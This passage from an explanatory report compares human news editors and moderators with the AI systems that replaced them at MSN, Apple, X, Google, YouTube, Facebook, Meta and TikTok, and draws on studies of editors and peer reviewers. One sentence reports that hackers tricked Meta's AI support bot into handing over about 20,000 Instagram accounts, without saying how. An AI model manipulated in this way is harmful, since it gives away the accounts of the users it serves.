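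A third case led to a lawsuit. In October 2023 a Hong Kong news site, BNN, used a photograph of the Irish broadcaster Dave Fanning to illustrate an article about the trial of a different broadcaster for alleged sexual offences. The Irish Examiner's *Dave Fanning sues website for using his picture in sex misconduct case* reports Fanning's allegation that MSN republished the article the same day. Fanning's solicitors believed that an AI program for aggregating stories had malfunctioned, according to The Journal's *Dave Fanning files defamation case over publication of news story*. An editor could have seen the problem without recognising Fanning, because the article explained that the law prevented the press from naming the accused man. It should not have carried any broadcaster's photograph.

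Later that month, the Guardian reported on the death of Lilie James, a 21-year-old woman found with serious head injuries at a school in Sydney. MSN republished the report beside an AI-generated poll that asked, "What do you think is the reason behind the woman's death?" The choices were murder, accident and suicide. *How Microsoft is making a mess of the news*, a CNN investigation by O'Sullivan and Gordon, describes readers' disgust and a letter of complaint from Anna Bateson, the Guardian Media Group's chief executive. Some readers demanded that the journalist, who had nothing to do with the poll, be fired, according to Search Engine Land's *The Guardian accuses Microsoft of damaging its reputation with offensive AI-generated poll*.

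That poll invited readers to guess how a young woman had died. Most people would recognise at once that this was cruel to her family, though a fact-checker would have found nothing false in the poll. Bateson reminded Microsoft that the Guardian had already asked it not to apply experimental AI to the newspaper's journalism. Microsoft then disabled polls on all news articles, which was quick and safe but also removed harmless polls that an editor could have left in place.

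### What else had changed at MSN

O'Sullivan and Gordon also list false stories that MSN featured that summer and autumn, including one that President Biden had fallen asleep during a silence for victims of the Maui wildfire. Former editors, including Ryn Pfeuffer, whose whole team lost their jobs in May 2020, told them that MSN would not have featured such articles prominently without AI. Their claim is plausible because several of the stories came from obscure sites that a professional editor would have distrusted, though former editors have reason to think well of their old work.

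Microsoft had changed its feed as well as its staff. It told CNN that in 2020 it began moving to a feed that an algorithm tailors to each reader's interests. A small team that could check one front page can't check a different page for every reader. Microsoft had also accepted low-quality sites as partners, and Race Track's obituary could not have reached MSN otherwise. The company would not tell CNN how many human editors remained, if any, so nobody outside it can say whether a person saw the obituary or the poll before publication.

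Brooker (2026), in *MSN removes publishers from platform without notice*, reports that Microsoft dropped several independent publishers from its list of MSN partners in the summer of 2026, with little or no explanation. One was the technology site Gadget Review, which a year earlier had drawn up to two million page views a day from MSN, or 98 percent of its traffic. Its founder thought that MSN was now favouring larger media brands. Microsoft cited "business, quality and operational considerations". If quality was the main reason, removing whole publishers was a rough substitute for an editor, because it shut out their good articles along with the bad ones. The British editors had made a point of finding good articles from small outlets.

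### Apple's notification summaries

Unlike MSN, Apple had no editors to remove. In October 2024 it introduced software that combines several notifications from one iPhone app into a one-sentence summary. In December, the software summarised BBC alerts about Luigi Mangione, the man arrested after the killing of the insurance executive Brian Thompson. The summary, which appeared under the BBC's name, falsely stated that Mangione had shot himself. SlashGear's *This Controversial AI Feature Is Back With iOS 26* mentions another false summary, which announced the arrest of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu.

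A BBC editor would have caught the Mangione error immediately, since the BBC had reported no such thing, but no editor was in a position to see it. Each phone combines whichever alerts are waiting on it into a summary, and its owner is usually the first person to read the result. Having people check every summary would be hopeless, so the realistic alternative was to show the BBC's own words. Publishers lost control of the final wording of their alerts even though they had lost no staff.

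The errors came to light because recipients noticed them and some of the summaries spread online. The BBC complained, and Apple first promised to make clearer which notifications its software had summarised, according to MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025). The Star's *Apple plans to disable AI features summarising news notifications* (2025) reports that on 16 January 2025 Apple announced it would suspend summaries for news. T3's *Apple Intelligence news notification summaries have been suspended* adds that the suspension also covered entertainment apps. Like Microsoft with its polls, Apple suspended the feature for a whole category, while other kinds of app kept it.

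The summaries returned in iOS 26, which Apple released in September 2025. In the test version, users had to choose whether to turn on news summaries and saw a red warning: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." They could also report a bad summary to Apple, according to 9to5Mac. The warning is honest, but it leaves the checking to readers, who have the least time for it and would have to open the original alerts. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* found strange summaries in the test version, and after the full release 9to5Mac noted that Apple had said little about what it had changed. Apple has since released iOS 27, which includes what *Apple Intelligence has 20+ brand new features in iOS 27* (Christoffel, 2026) calls the next generation of its AI, so the errors of 2025 are a poor guide to how accurate the summaries are now.

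### Grok's trending news on X

Twitter once had a curation team that worked on its trending topics. The team was gone by April 2024, when the company, which Elon Musk had bought and renamed X, updated its Explore page. X's chatbot, Grok, now wrote the headlines and summaries there. Nieman Lab (2024) reported that on the first day of the new version, the page promoted the headline "Iran Strikes Tel Aviv with Heavy Missiles", though no such attack had taken place.

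The news site Mashable saw the item while it was trending, and a screenshot from a popular streamer's broadcast also preserved it. Mashable's article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, notes that Musk had not hired new editors to write the summaries, so no person handled that step. An editor would have looked for the story elsewhere. Every major news site would have led with a missile strike on Tel Aviv within minutes, so its absence would have been reason enough to wait. Facebook's curators used to make a similar check.

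Jokes caused several other errors that month. After the basketball player Klay Thompson had a bad game, Grok reported that he was accused of vandalising houses with bricks. In basketball slang, a "brick" is a badly missed shot. Users then joked that Thompson had vandalised their homes too, and PC Gamer's *Twitter users have been confusing Elon Musk's Grok AI with fake news* describes how Grok seemed to treat these posts as confirmation. An editor who followed basketball would have understood the joke, and any other editor might still have asked why there was no police report. Gizmodo collected more examples, including one in which Grok used the satirical newspaper The Onion as a source.

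It is unclear how reliable these summaries are in late 2026. Later evidence about Grok mostly concerns its replies to users' questions, which is a different task. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined one case in which a user posted an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport and insisted that it was real. Grok contradicted him when he asked it to check, yet other users later tagged it 353 times about the same video. DFRLab criticised Grok's fact-checking overall, but here Grok's first answer was more accurate than the human uploader's claim.

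### Google's headlines in Discover

Google Discover is a personalised stream of articles and videos that appears without a search, for instance under the search box in Google's phone app. *Explaining Google Discover* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it has sent more readers to news sites than any other part of Google since 2025. In late 2025, Google began testing AI-written headlines of about four words on some of the stories. The technology site Ars Technica had warned readers not to expect Valve's new Steam Machine to be priced like a games console. Discover gave the article the headline "Steam Machine price revealed", but Android Authority points out that the article revealed no price. 9to5Google found that its article about fast wireless charging making little difference had been given the false headline "Qi2 slows older Pixels". The Decoder's *Google AI rewrites news headlines for its Discover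 feed* observes that Google's software was breaking the company's existing written rule against clickbait in Discover.

Google first described its AI-written headlines in Discover as a small experiment. In January 2026 it told The Verge that they were now a feature that "performs well for user satisfaction". *Google won’t stop replacing our news headlines with terrible AI* (Hollister, 2026) reports a recent example, "US reverses foreign drone ban", which appeared above a PCMag article that raised the same claim as a question and answered it with "No". Anyone who read the article before writing the headline would have known the claim was wrong. Google has not described any human check before these headlines appear. The errors became public because journalists looked at Discover on their own phones and recognised their colleagues' work.

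In its defence, Google says that these headlines belong to topic overviews, which draw on several sites, and that it is not rewriting any one article's headline. Combining reports may explain the drone error, since PCMag had mentioned that other outlets were running misleading headlines on the subject, and the software could have repeated theirs. But the overview looks like an ordinary story, with the notice about AI hidden behind a "See more" button, and Android Authority's *Does this headline even matter?* (2026) warns that readers may blame the publisher. User satisfaction is also a weak test of accuracy, because someone who reads "US reverses foreign drone ban" and scrolls on may never find out that it was wrong.

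Hollister did see less egregious clickbait in January than in December. He also found a bad headline that a person had written and Google's software had left unchanged. Screen Rant had advertised a free download of a Star Wars game, available for less than 24 hours, but disclosed only far down the article that there was a single copy to give away.

Google has since extended its use of AI in Discover, though Columbia Journalism Review's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026) reports that it had no plans to roll out a related test that rewrote headlines in ordinary search results. *Google Discover now wants you to read and see less* (Sharma, 2026) describes a test of a "Dive deeper" button that opens an AI-written overview instead of the publisher's page. The next month, *Google Is Hiring To Generate AI Content For Discover* (Southern, 2026) reported on job advertisements for teams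 that would generate content for the feed. Google also uses software to keep material out. *Google Brings Search's AI Slop Signals To Discover* (Southern, 2026) reports on company slides showing an automatic check for low-quality content, along with signals aimed at "AI slop", meaning poor material mass-produced with AI.

### How common are these errors?

These incidents became known because they were striking and because somebody with an audience objected. Thirlwall had a large following, the BBC and the Guardian could write to the companies directly, and Hollister edits a technology site. A dull headline that misstates a council's budget is much less likely to be reported. Press Gazette's *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) contains a running list of AI mistakes in journalism, but the list can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody counts the items that went out without trouble.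 It also leaves out the mistakes that human editors would have made with the same material.

MSN and Discover personalise the selection each reader sees, which makes counting even harder, as it did for the Washington Post with Trending. The companies could sample their own output and publish the results, but Microsoft would not even tell CNN how many editors it had.

The New York Times found that about one in ten answers in AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's search results, was incorrect, according to Columbia Journalism Review. News editors never had the job of answering search queries, so this figure can't show how much accuracy MSN or Discover lost by doing without editors.

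## What happened when automated systems took over from moderators?

Moderation is better documented than news curation, because the large platforms publish how many items they remove and, usually, how many of those decisions people appeal. When the pandemic began in March 2020, YouTube and Facebook sent their reviewers home and gave more of the decisions to software. This was close to a natural experiment, because the companies made the change to protect staff, not because the software had become good enough. Since then, TikTok and Facebook's parent company, Meta, have replaced moderators on purpose.

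### YouTube in the spring of 2020

YouTube's software normally flagged videos that might break the rules and sent them to people to assess. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), those reviewers found every quarter that millions of flagged videos did not break the rules. That is a large number compared with the 6.1 million videos YouTube removed in the first quarter of 2020. Flagging so many harmless videos was acceptable because a person would usually review them.

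With far fewer reviewers, YouTube chose to let software remove videos without a human check, knowing that some would be innocent. The other option it saw was to remove only what the remaining staff had time to check, which would have kept accuracy high but left more rule-breaking videos online. For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled. The removed videos included dares and challenges that people had posted innocently but that might endanger children.

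From April to June 2020, YouTube removed 11,401,696 videos, its highest total for any quarter. This was about 87 percent more than the 6.1 million removed in the previous quarter, although the company described it as more than double. Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020) gives a total of 8,988,500 for the same months of 2019, so the increase over a year was only 27 percent. The first quarter of 2020 was low by comparison, which makes the increase from it look larger.

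### What the appeals can show

When YouTube removes a video, its creator can appeal, and a person then upholds or reverses the decision. MyJoyOnline (2020) reports that appeals rose from 165,941 in the first quarter to 325,439 in the second. Reinstatements rose from 41,000 to 161,000, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*. The share of appealed removals that reviewers reversed therefore rose from 25 percent to just under 50.

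Appeals doubled mainly because YouTube removed nearly twice as many videos. Creators appealed 2.9 percent of the removals, compared with 2.7 percent the quarter before, but their appeals were twice as likely to succeed.

About half of the appeals succeeded, but that rate can't be applied to all removals because few were appealed. The 161,000 reinstated videos were 1.4 percent of removals, and failed appeals were another 1.4 percent. The other 97 percent, about 11.1 million videos, were never appealed. The overall error rate could therefore range from 1.4 percent, if all the unappealed removals were correct, to nearly 99 percent, if all were wrong. Neither extreme is believable. An error rate of 5 percent among the unappealed videos would bring the total to about 715,000 wrongful removals, and a rate of 20 percent would bring it to about 2.4 million.

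The appealed videos don't represent the rest, because creators choose whether to appeal. A spammer who knows the rules has little reason to try, which suggests that removals without an appeal were more often correct. But three-quarters of the removed videos had ten views or fewer, and many people would not bother to defend a video that almost nobody had watched. YouTube had also stopped issuing strikes, its formal penalties against creators, for removals that no person had reviewed, unless it was very confident that the video broke the rules. That was fair to creators, but it gave them less reason to appeal a mistaken removal.

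The appeals data have smaller problems too. Creators have 30 days to appeal, according to Google's *Transparency Report*, so some of the spring's appeals concerned videos removed in March. The people who decide appeals also make mistakes. Appeals against removals don't measure missed violations, because those videos are still online.

### Two changes at once

YouTube's reinstatement rate doubled while its appeal rate barely changed, which is good evidence that wrongful removals became more common. This increase can't be attributed to the loss of human review alone, because YouTube had also decided to remove videos on weaker evidence. The effect of changing the staff on Facebook's Trending list in 2016 is also hard to isolate, because their instructions changed on the same day.

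At YouTube, though, the loss of reviewers and the cautious policy were connected. Suppose that software flags 100 videos, of which 40 break the rules. If careful reviewers check them all, the platform removes only those 40, and the false alarms take up only the reviewers' time. Without reviewers, it can remove all 100, including 60 that should have stayed. Or it can remove only the 30 that the software rates most likely to break the rules. If 27 of those do, the platform wrongly removes three videos and misses 13 violations. YouTube didn't have to make this choice when it had reviewers, so losing them was still partly responsible for the extra errors that came from its cautious policy.

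YouTube began bringing more reviewers back that September. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, told the Financial Times that the machines "couldn't be as precise as humans" and that YouTube had erred on the side of protecting users. Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020) quotes him as saying people were needed for nuanced decisions, especially about hate speech, medical misinformation and harassment. YouTube had previously reported having roughly 10,000 human reviewers, but the article has no figure for how many had gone home or returned.

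Mohan's examples made up a small share of the spring's removals. Child safety accounted for 33.5 percent and spam for 28.3 percent, while hateful or abusive videos and harassment together accounted for 1.6 percent. Even a large change in the quality of decisions about hate speech would barely have changed the overall figures.

### Facebook in the same quarter

Facebook's enforcement rose in some categories and fell sharply in others. The figures below count the pieces of content it acted against in 2020. The first two quarters' figures come from Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury*, and the third quarter's come from Rosen (2020), *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*.

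| Category | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 | 1.3 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | about 1 million | 479,000 | 1.0 million |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | 19.2 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | 12.4 million |
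| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |

The two Instagram categories are the clearest sign that reviewers mattered. Enforcement in both fell sharply when reviewers went home and had recovered by the autumn. However, the company was still short of reviewers then, and it credited improved software for part of the general rise in detection.

Suicide and self-injury content on Facebook itself is a weaker example. The number of actions there fell from 1.7 million to 911,000, but it had been 5 million in the last quarter of 2019. Most of the fall therefore came before April, and reviewers were at work for most of that time. The company also later revised some of its 2020 figures for this category, according to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments*.

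In Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020), a reporter asked Guy Rosen, the vice president in charge of this work, why the most egregious material should need people more than hate speech did. Rosen answered mainly that such material is very hard to review at home with other people around, so the fall in actions partly reflects where people could do their jobs, not only where software lacked judgment. He added that people made some of the more nuanced decisions, which software then applied more widely. Once a reviewer had judged a video, the software could find identical and near-identical copies. Instagram's loss of about a million actions could therefore have come from far fewer missing human decisions.

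The rise in hate speech removals had a different cause. Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, credited better detection in English and more automation in languages such as Spanish, Arabic and Burmese. When a French journalist asked whether people stuck at home had posted more hate, he repeated that automation was driving the increase. He may have been right, but nobody could check whether the extra removals were correct, because Facebook had almost stopped hearing appeals. Users could still register disagreement, which staff studied in bulk to look for mistakes.

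Those bulk checks probably explain how Facebook restored 533,000 posts it had removed as terrorist content, apparently without processing any appeals in that category, which puzzled Gizmodo. The restored posts equal about 6 percent of the 8.7 million pieces of terrorist content Facebook acted against that quarter, though some may have been removed before then. As with YouTube's 1.4 percent, the true error rate could be much higher.

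Facebook also lost some of its ability to measure harmful content. That quarter, it did not estimate the share of content views that were of posts breaking its rules on violent and graphic content, a measure called prevalence, because it had put removing harmful posts ahead of measuring them. Enforcement in that category fell by 40 percent, and without that estimate the report could not show whether users were seeing more violence as a result.

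By August most reviewers were back at work, mainly from home, but Facebook had sped up a reorganisation in which software ranked cases by severity and acted first on more of them. Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) found that the company was still not fully reviewing everything users flagged.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in April 2020 that the new automated moderation should be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. Two of its staff returned to the subject in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026).

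### Meta's plan of March 2026

On 19 March 2026 Meta announced that more advanced AI would take over much of its moderation during the next few years and that the company would rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture, the firm that once supplied the Trending curators, as one contractor Meta has used. Meta employed thousands of contract reviewers and did not disclose how many it would cut, according to Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators*.

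The new systems use language models, which can process the wording and context of a post in ways the classifiers of 2020 could not. In early tests reported by Meta (2026), one system found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Another recognised an account takeover from a login in a new place, a changed password and profile edits, which would each look harmless to a reviewer in isolation. Meta also said that the systems work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, whereas it had previously covered about 80 languages.

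The most informative result is Meta's report that its AI caught twice as many violations involving sexual solicitation by adults as review teams did, with a mistake rate more than 60 percent lower. If the software improved on both counts, it was better at telling violations from harmless posts, whereas YouTube's software in 2020 was just stricter. Reviewers in this area also work through a great deal of unpleasant and repetitive material, so there is a good case for sparing them.

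Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) lists the work that people would still do: writing the policies, training and evaluating the systems, reporting to law enforcement and making the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. The person who decides such an appeal takes no part in the original decision to disable the account. Users can still appeal against the removal of a single post, but Meta did not promise that a person would decide those appeals.

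Meta also said that before using a system, it compares the software's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and requires each model to meet "specific accuracy benchmarks", but it did not publish the benchmarks.

The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, responded within days. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in neglected languages. They also warned that AI still struggled with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They urged Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

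### Half of the review requests

The change was moving faster than "the next few years" suggested. In June the Financial Times reported that language models had already replaced about half of human review requests. Meta planned to raise the share above 90 percent for some types of content by the end of the year. That figure is a share of certain review tasks, but Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, presented it as a share of the workforce. Reports also disagree about when the first half was replaced. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* places it in 2025, which would put much of the replacement before the March announcement.

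Meta trained its moderation models partly on human reviewers' earlier decisions in appeals, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). It had been using Google's Gemini and told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Insiders thought the main purpose was to save billions of dollars and help pay for Meta's spending on AI. Meta denied this and said the aim was better quality.

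In June, employees also complained that the rollout was too fast, that the models blocked or hid harmless posts, and that there were too few measures of how well the models were doing. Meta rejected the criticism, saying that in tests the models made 13 percent fewer errors than people and found 10 percent more violations.

### What Meta's staff told the Guardian

In November 2026 the Guardian published further accounts from people inside Meta. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, quotes one who called the situation "a mess" and had tried to contact certain teams but found they no longer existed. Staff said that the AI often missed nuance, particularly outside English, and took down posts that should have stayed. Those who remained worked in "skeleton teams". Harrison Dupré writes that some teams had half or two-thirds of their former staff, but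 *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), a bdnews24.com report on the same Guardian article, says that they had lost half or two-thirds.

An employee complained that it had become much harder to reach anyone who could help with a difficult case, even for people who knew somebody at Meta. Facebook's Trending curators could ask copy editors and shift leaders when the written rules didn't cover a case. Meta's staff seem to have had a similar informal way to get help. Testing the AI's decisions on individual posts would not reveal that this was missing.

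The bdnews24.com report also cites Repro Uncensored, a group that recorded 210 takedowns of accounts on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the earlier monthly rate. The increase is consistent with what staff described, but the figures include only cases that reached the group, which may have become better known in the meantime. They also do not separate wrongful takedowns from correct ones, or decisions by software from decisions by people.

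Meta replied that the same rules apply to everyone and that claims of political bias were baseless. It also said that in its "latest tests" its systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans and found 10 percent more violations. It had given the same figures in June, so either performance had stayed the same for five months or Meta was repeating an old result.

### Could both accounts be true?

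An average can improve while some users fare much worse. In a hypothetical example, human reviewers decide 10 percent of cases wrongly in every language. The AI that replaces them gets 8 percent wrong in the 90 percent of cases that are straightforward, and 15 percent wrong in the 10 percent that depend on local slang or politics. The overall error rate falls by 13 percent, to 8.7 percent, but people with difficult cases face 50 percent more mistakes. Meta's average therefore does not refute what its staff described.

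The staff accounts do not disprove the average either. Employees hear about the cases that go wrong, and they were watching colleagues lose their jobs. Human moderators also misjudged nuance, and the published accounts include no count of how often the AI does. Some of the trouble may also come from the staff cuts. Users might have found errors easier to fix if Meta had introduced the same models but kept all its specialists and escalation teams.

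Meta has data that could settle much of this, but it has not published the number of cases in its tests, the languages they came from, or the results for each language and type of content. It also has not explained whether "mistakes" means only wrongful removals, or who decided the right answer when the software and a reviewer disagreed. The March account refers to Meta's most experienced reviewers, while the later statements refer only to "humans", so it is unclear whom the software outperformed. This matters because a 13 percent improvement on a veteran with time to think would mean more than the same improvement on a contractor working quickly.

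Tests on past cases also miss what happens when people start probing the system. Hutchinson reports that hackers got into about 20,000 Instagram accounts by tricking Meta's AI support bot. That bot handled support rather than moderation, but people also work hard to evade moderation. Software can repeat one fault across a whole platform. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled wrongful removals.

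### TikTok's moderators

TikTok has also been moving towards moderation led by AI, and in August 2025 it announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. Elton (2026) reports in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* that dismissed workers are fighting back.

TikTok points out that software already does most of its moderation. The company removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97 percent of them with automated detection. No workforce of a realistic size could look at that many videos, and people would have been slower to remove the obvious violations.

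Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told Elton that moderators are the "front line" and protect the public from what the software lets through. She said they remove pornography, terrorist material, child sexual exploitation, rape and self-harm, among other things. Her list gives some support to both sides, because missing such videos does serious harm, but watching them for a living is also harmful, and moderators don't have to see the ones that software removes.

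The 97 percent figure does not show that TikTok can do without the moderators. Even if the true share is slightly higher, the remaining removals could amount to about five million videos in three months. Software takes the easy cases first, so those videos probably include many that are hard for it to judge. The figure also leaves out the videos that moderators reviewed and decided to keep, which numbered in the millions each quarter at YouTube. And "automated detection" may mean only that software flagged a video first. YouTube's software first detected 95 percent of the videos the company removed in the spring of 2020, yet that summer the company was already preparing to bring its reviewers back.

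## How good were the human gatekeepers, and when did software do better?

Human editors and moderators disagree with each other, make mistakes and cost money. They can't arrange a separate page for each of 20 million readers, and some of what moderators have to watch harms them. The failures at MSN and Meta therefore look less bad beside real editors and moderators than beside ideal ones, who would have time to check everything and never get tired. If experts decide many cases almost at random, a company that replaces them with cheap, consistent software may lose very little. Tests support this argument fairly well for arranging a page of approved articles, but much less well for judging what a post means.

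### Amazon's editors

Amazon replaced editors with software early. Its editorial department used to write promotional text for products and choose which ones to feature. Around 2000 the company came to rely on data about customers' past purchases, and it dismissed most of the writers and editors or moved them to other departments. Many of them blamed an algorithm called Amabot, according to *'The Everything Store'*, a Christian Science Monitor article about the book of that name.

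Earlier recommendation software looked for customers with similar tastes. Amazon's method compares products instead, according to the IEEE Computer Society. It lists items similar to those a customer has bought or rated. This takes as little as a thousandth of the data space, so the method works for hundreds of millions of customers.

Recommending products suits software unusually well because a shop wants sales and can count them. A poor suggestion also does little harm, so the editors had not been protecting customers from much. But a new book by an unknown writer has no sales history for software to match, whereas an editor who had read it could recommend it on the first day.

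### The editor and the algorithm

A fair comparison between software and an editor requires both to serve the same readers on the same days. In *The Editor and the Algorithm*, Peukert, Sen and Claussen (2024) made this comparison at a large German news site that depends on advertising. Their experiment began in December 2017 and lasted about five months. Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2021) describe the design in an earlier working paper with the same title.

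Each time someone opened the homepage, the system randomly showed either the editor's page or a slightly altered one. The top three articles were the same on both, but on the altered page an algorithm filled the fourth position with an article from the category the reader was most likely to click on. It based this choice on the reader's past clicks and what other people were currently reading. It could choose only from the roughly 80 articles that editors had already put on the homepage, and it typically moved its choice up ten places.

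In a simple comparison of all visits, the algorithm's choice drew 1.1 percent fewer clicks than the editor's. When the researchers compared each reader's visits with and without the algorithm, its choice drew about 4 percent more. Much of the difference between these results probably comes from people who visited only once. They made up about a fifth of the sample, the algorithm had no data on them, and the second comparison excludes them. A site would therefore have lost a few clicks by letting the algorithm fill the fourth position for everyone, but gained some by using it only for regular readers.

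The editor did better with readers who had made up to three earlier visits. The algorithm began to do better at about five visits. For readers with 50 visits it drew 18.5 percent more clicks, and visits beyond 50 added little.

The editor also did better on days of surprising news, such as sudden turns in Germany's coalition talks or gold medals at the Winter Olympics. Human insight may explain only part of this advantage, because the algorithm updated its predictions for each reader just once a day. The software could also fail without anyone noticing. In January 2018 a coding error cut it off from new personal data, and its clicks fell to about 11 percent below the editor's. The error lasted six days even though the site followed its traffic figures closely.

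Readers' choices became narrower too. Claussen and colleagues measured this by summing the squares of each category's percentage share of a person's clicks. Someone who reads only sport scores 10,000, and someone who splits their clicks equally between sport and politics scores 5,000. The average was about 7,500, and the algorithm raised it by 6 percent. The effect grew with repeated visits and was larger for people whose reading was already narrow. It came from a single position on the page, so a fully personalised page might have a larger effect, but nobody tested one.

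The published version estimates that the best combination of editor and algorithm could raise clicks by up to 13 percent. *Algorithmic recommendation technology or human curation?* (Kizielewicz, 2023) adds that experienced editors did better than less experienced ones. This is evidence of skill, since experience would make no difference if the editors were only guessing.

The financial gain was modest. The working paper estimates that automating the whole page would bring in about $18,000 a month, compared with roughly $7,000 for a data scientist to run the system. The estimate assumes that the gain in the fourth position would carry over to every other position.

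The results for particular kinds of readers and days should be treated with some caution. The trial's public registry entry, Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2019), *The Editor vs. the Algorithm*, records more than 100 million visits, but the researchers registered the trial only after collecting the data. Registration therefore did not stop them from choosing which subgroups to report after seeing the results.

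### What clicks leave out

The editors had approved all 80 articles, so the experiment only compares two ways of arranging acceptable journalism. It can't show whether software would have held back a hoax like the Megyn Kelly story.

A click also doesn't show whether the reader finished the article, learned anything from it or felt cheated by the headline. An editor may put a report on pension reform in fourth place even though they expect it to lose readers, and in the experiment this counts against the editor.

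Claussen and colleagues defend clicks as a measure partly because the categories editors favour on the homepage also attract the most clicks. But articles get many of their clicks from being on the homepage, so the pattern would look much the same if editors had chosen stories for their importance and readers had clicked on whatever appeared there.

### Two committees, the same papers

News editors rarely judge the same story twice without knowing it, so better measurements of experts' consistency come from science. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees of researchers, each of which decided which papers to accept. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees reached opposite decisions on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or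 26 percent.

The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment with 882 papers without telling the committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* that 203 papers, or 23 percent, received opposite decisions. If both committees had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on about 35 percent. The reviewers did better than chance, but were closer to chance than to full agreement. In both years, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

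Agreement within a committee was not a reliable sign that it was right. On 24 papers in 2021, each committee was unanimous, but the two reached opposite verdicts. Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical concerns, which is closer to a moderator's work. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but they flagged only three of the same papers. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of less than one paper on average, so the flags carried some information, though very little.

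NeurIPS is probably not unusual in this. *The Review Lottery* (2026) built a simulation from the reviews of another machine learning conference, ICLR, and the simulation reproduced the 2021 rate of disagreement.

Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence also counted the citations to the 2014 papers. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no relation to later citations. Among the rejected papers they could trace, higher scores went with somewhat more citations. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers were good at spotting poor papers and bad at spotting the best ones. However, citations are a rough measure of quality.

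### Noise, bias and legitimate disagreement

Reviewers can differ because of noise, bias, or legitimate disagreement, and each calls for a different remedy. Noise is variation unrelated to the item, as when a tired reviewer gives a lower score in the evening than in the morning. Bias is error that leans the same way each time, as when a reviewer marks down every paper from an unfamiliar field. In a legitimate disagreement, reviewers understand the item equally well but value different things, such as an original idea or a thorough test.

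Cortes and Lawrence used a simple model to divide up the scores at NeurIPS. Reviewer *j*'s score for paper *i* is

*y*<sub>ij</sub> = *f*<sub>i</sub> + *b*<sub>j</sub> + *ε*<sub>ij</sub>

Here *f* is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, *b* is how generous or harsh the reviewer generally is, and *ε* is the reviewer's individual opinion of that paper. Their variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. General harshness explained less than a tenth of the variation, and the organisers could correct for it. The rest was split almost equally between shared quality and individual opinion.

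That individual part includes both noise and legitimate disagreement. Separating them would require the same reviewer to judge the same paper again after forgetting the first reading, which was not part of the experiment.

In a 2021 survey, the organisers showed the senior reviewers who had handled the disputed papers what the other committee had written. In 48 percent of the answers, the reviewers called the paper a borderline case with no real disagreement. In 45 percent they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7 percent they preferred the other committee's. Beygelzimer and colleagues also found plain mistakes, rather than differences of opinion, in cases where one committee missed an incorrect proof or closely related earlier work that the other had noticed.

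Adding reviewers reduces noise, because their random errors tend to cancel out. Software can reduce it further by treating identical items identically. Neither method removes a bias that all the reviewers share or that the software has learned. In an example from Cortes and Lawrence, two committees that accept papers according to how many references they contain would agree perfectly even though their decisions were wrong.

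They also argue that when a system makes errors, it may be better for the errors to vary. Of the 680 rejected papers they could trace, 427 had appeared in other publications. Similarly, a story that White's wire editor rejected could still appear in the next town's newspaper. If one model moderates an entire platform and misjudges someone's way of speaking, that person will face the same error with every post.

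This can happen with reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of the targeted group now use themselves. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) compared models' decisions on such language with the majority view of human annotators. Agreement was poor, and for one slur some families of models agreed with people less often than chance. WildGuard, a model built for moderation, was right only 37 percent of the time. These errors mainly affect the people whom rules against slurs are supposed to protect.

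### Language models against professional reviewers

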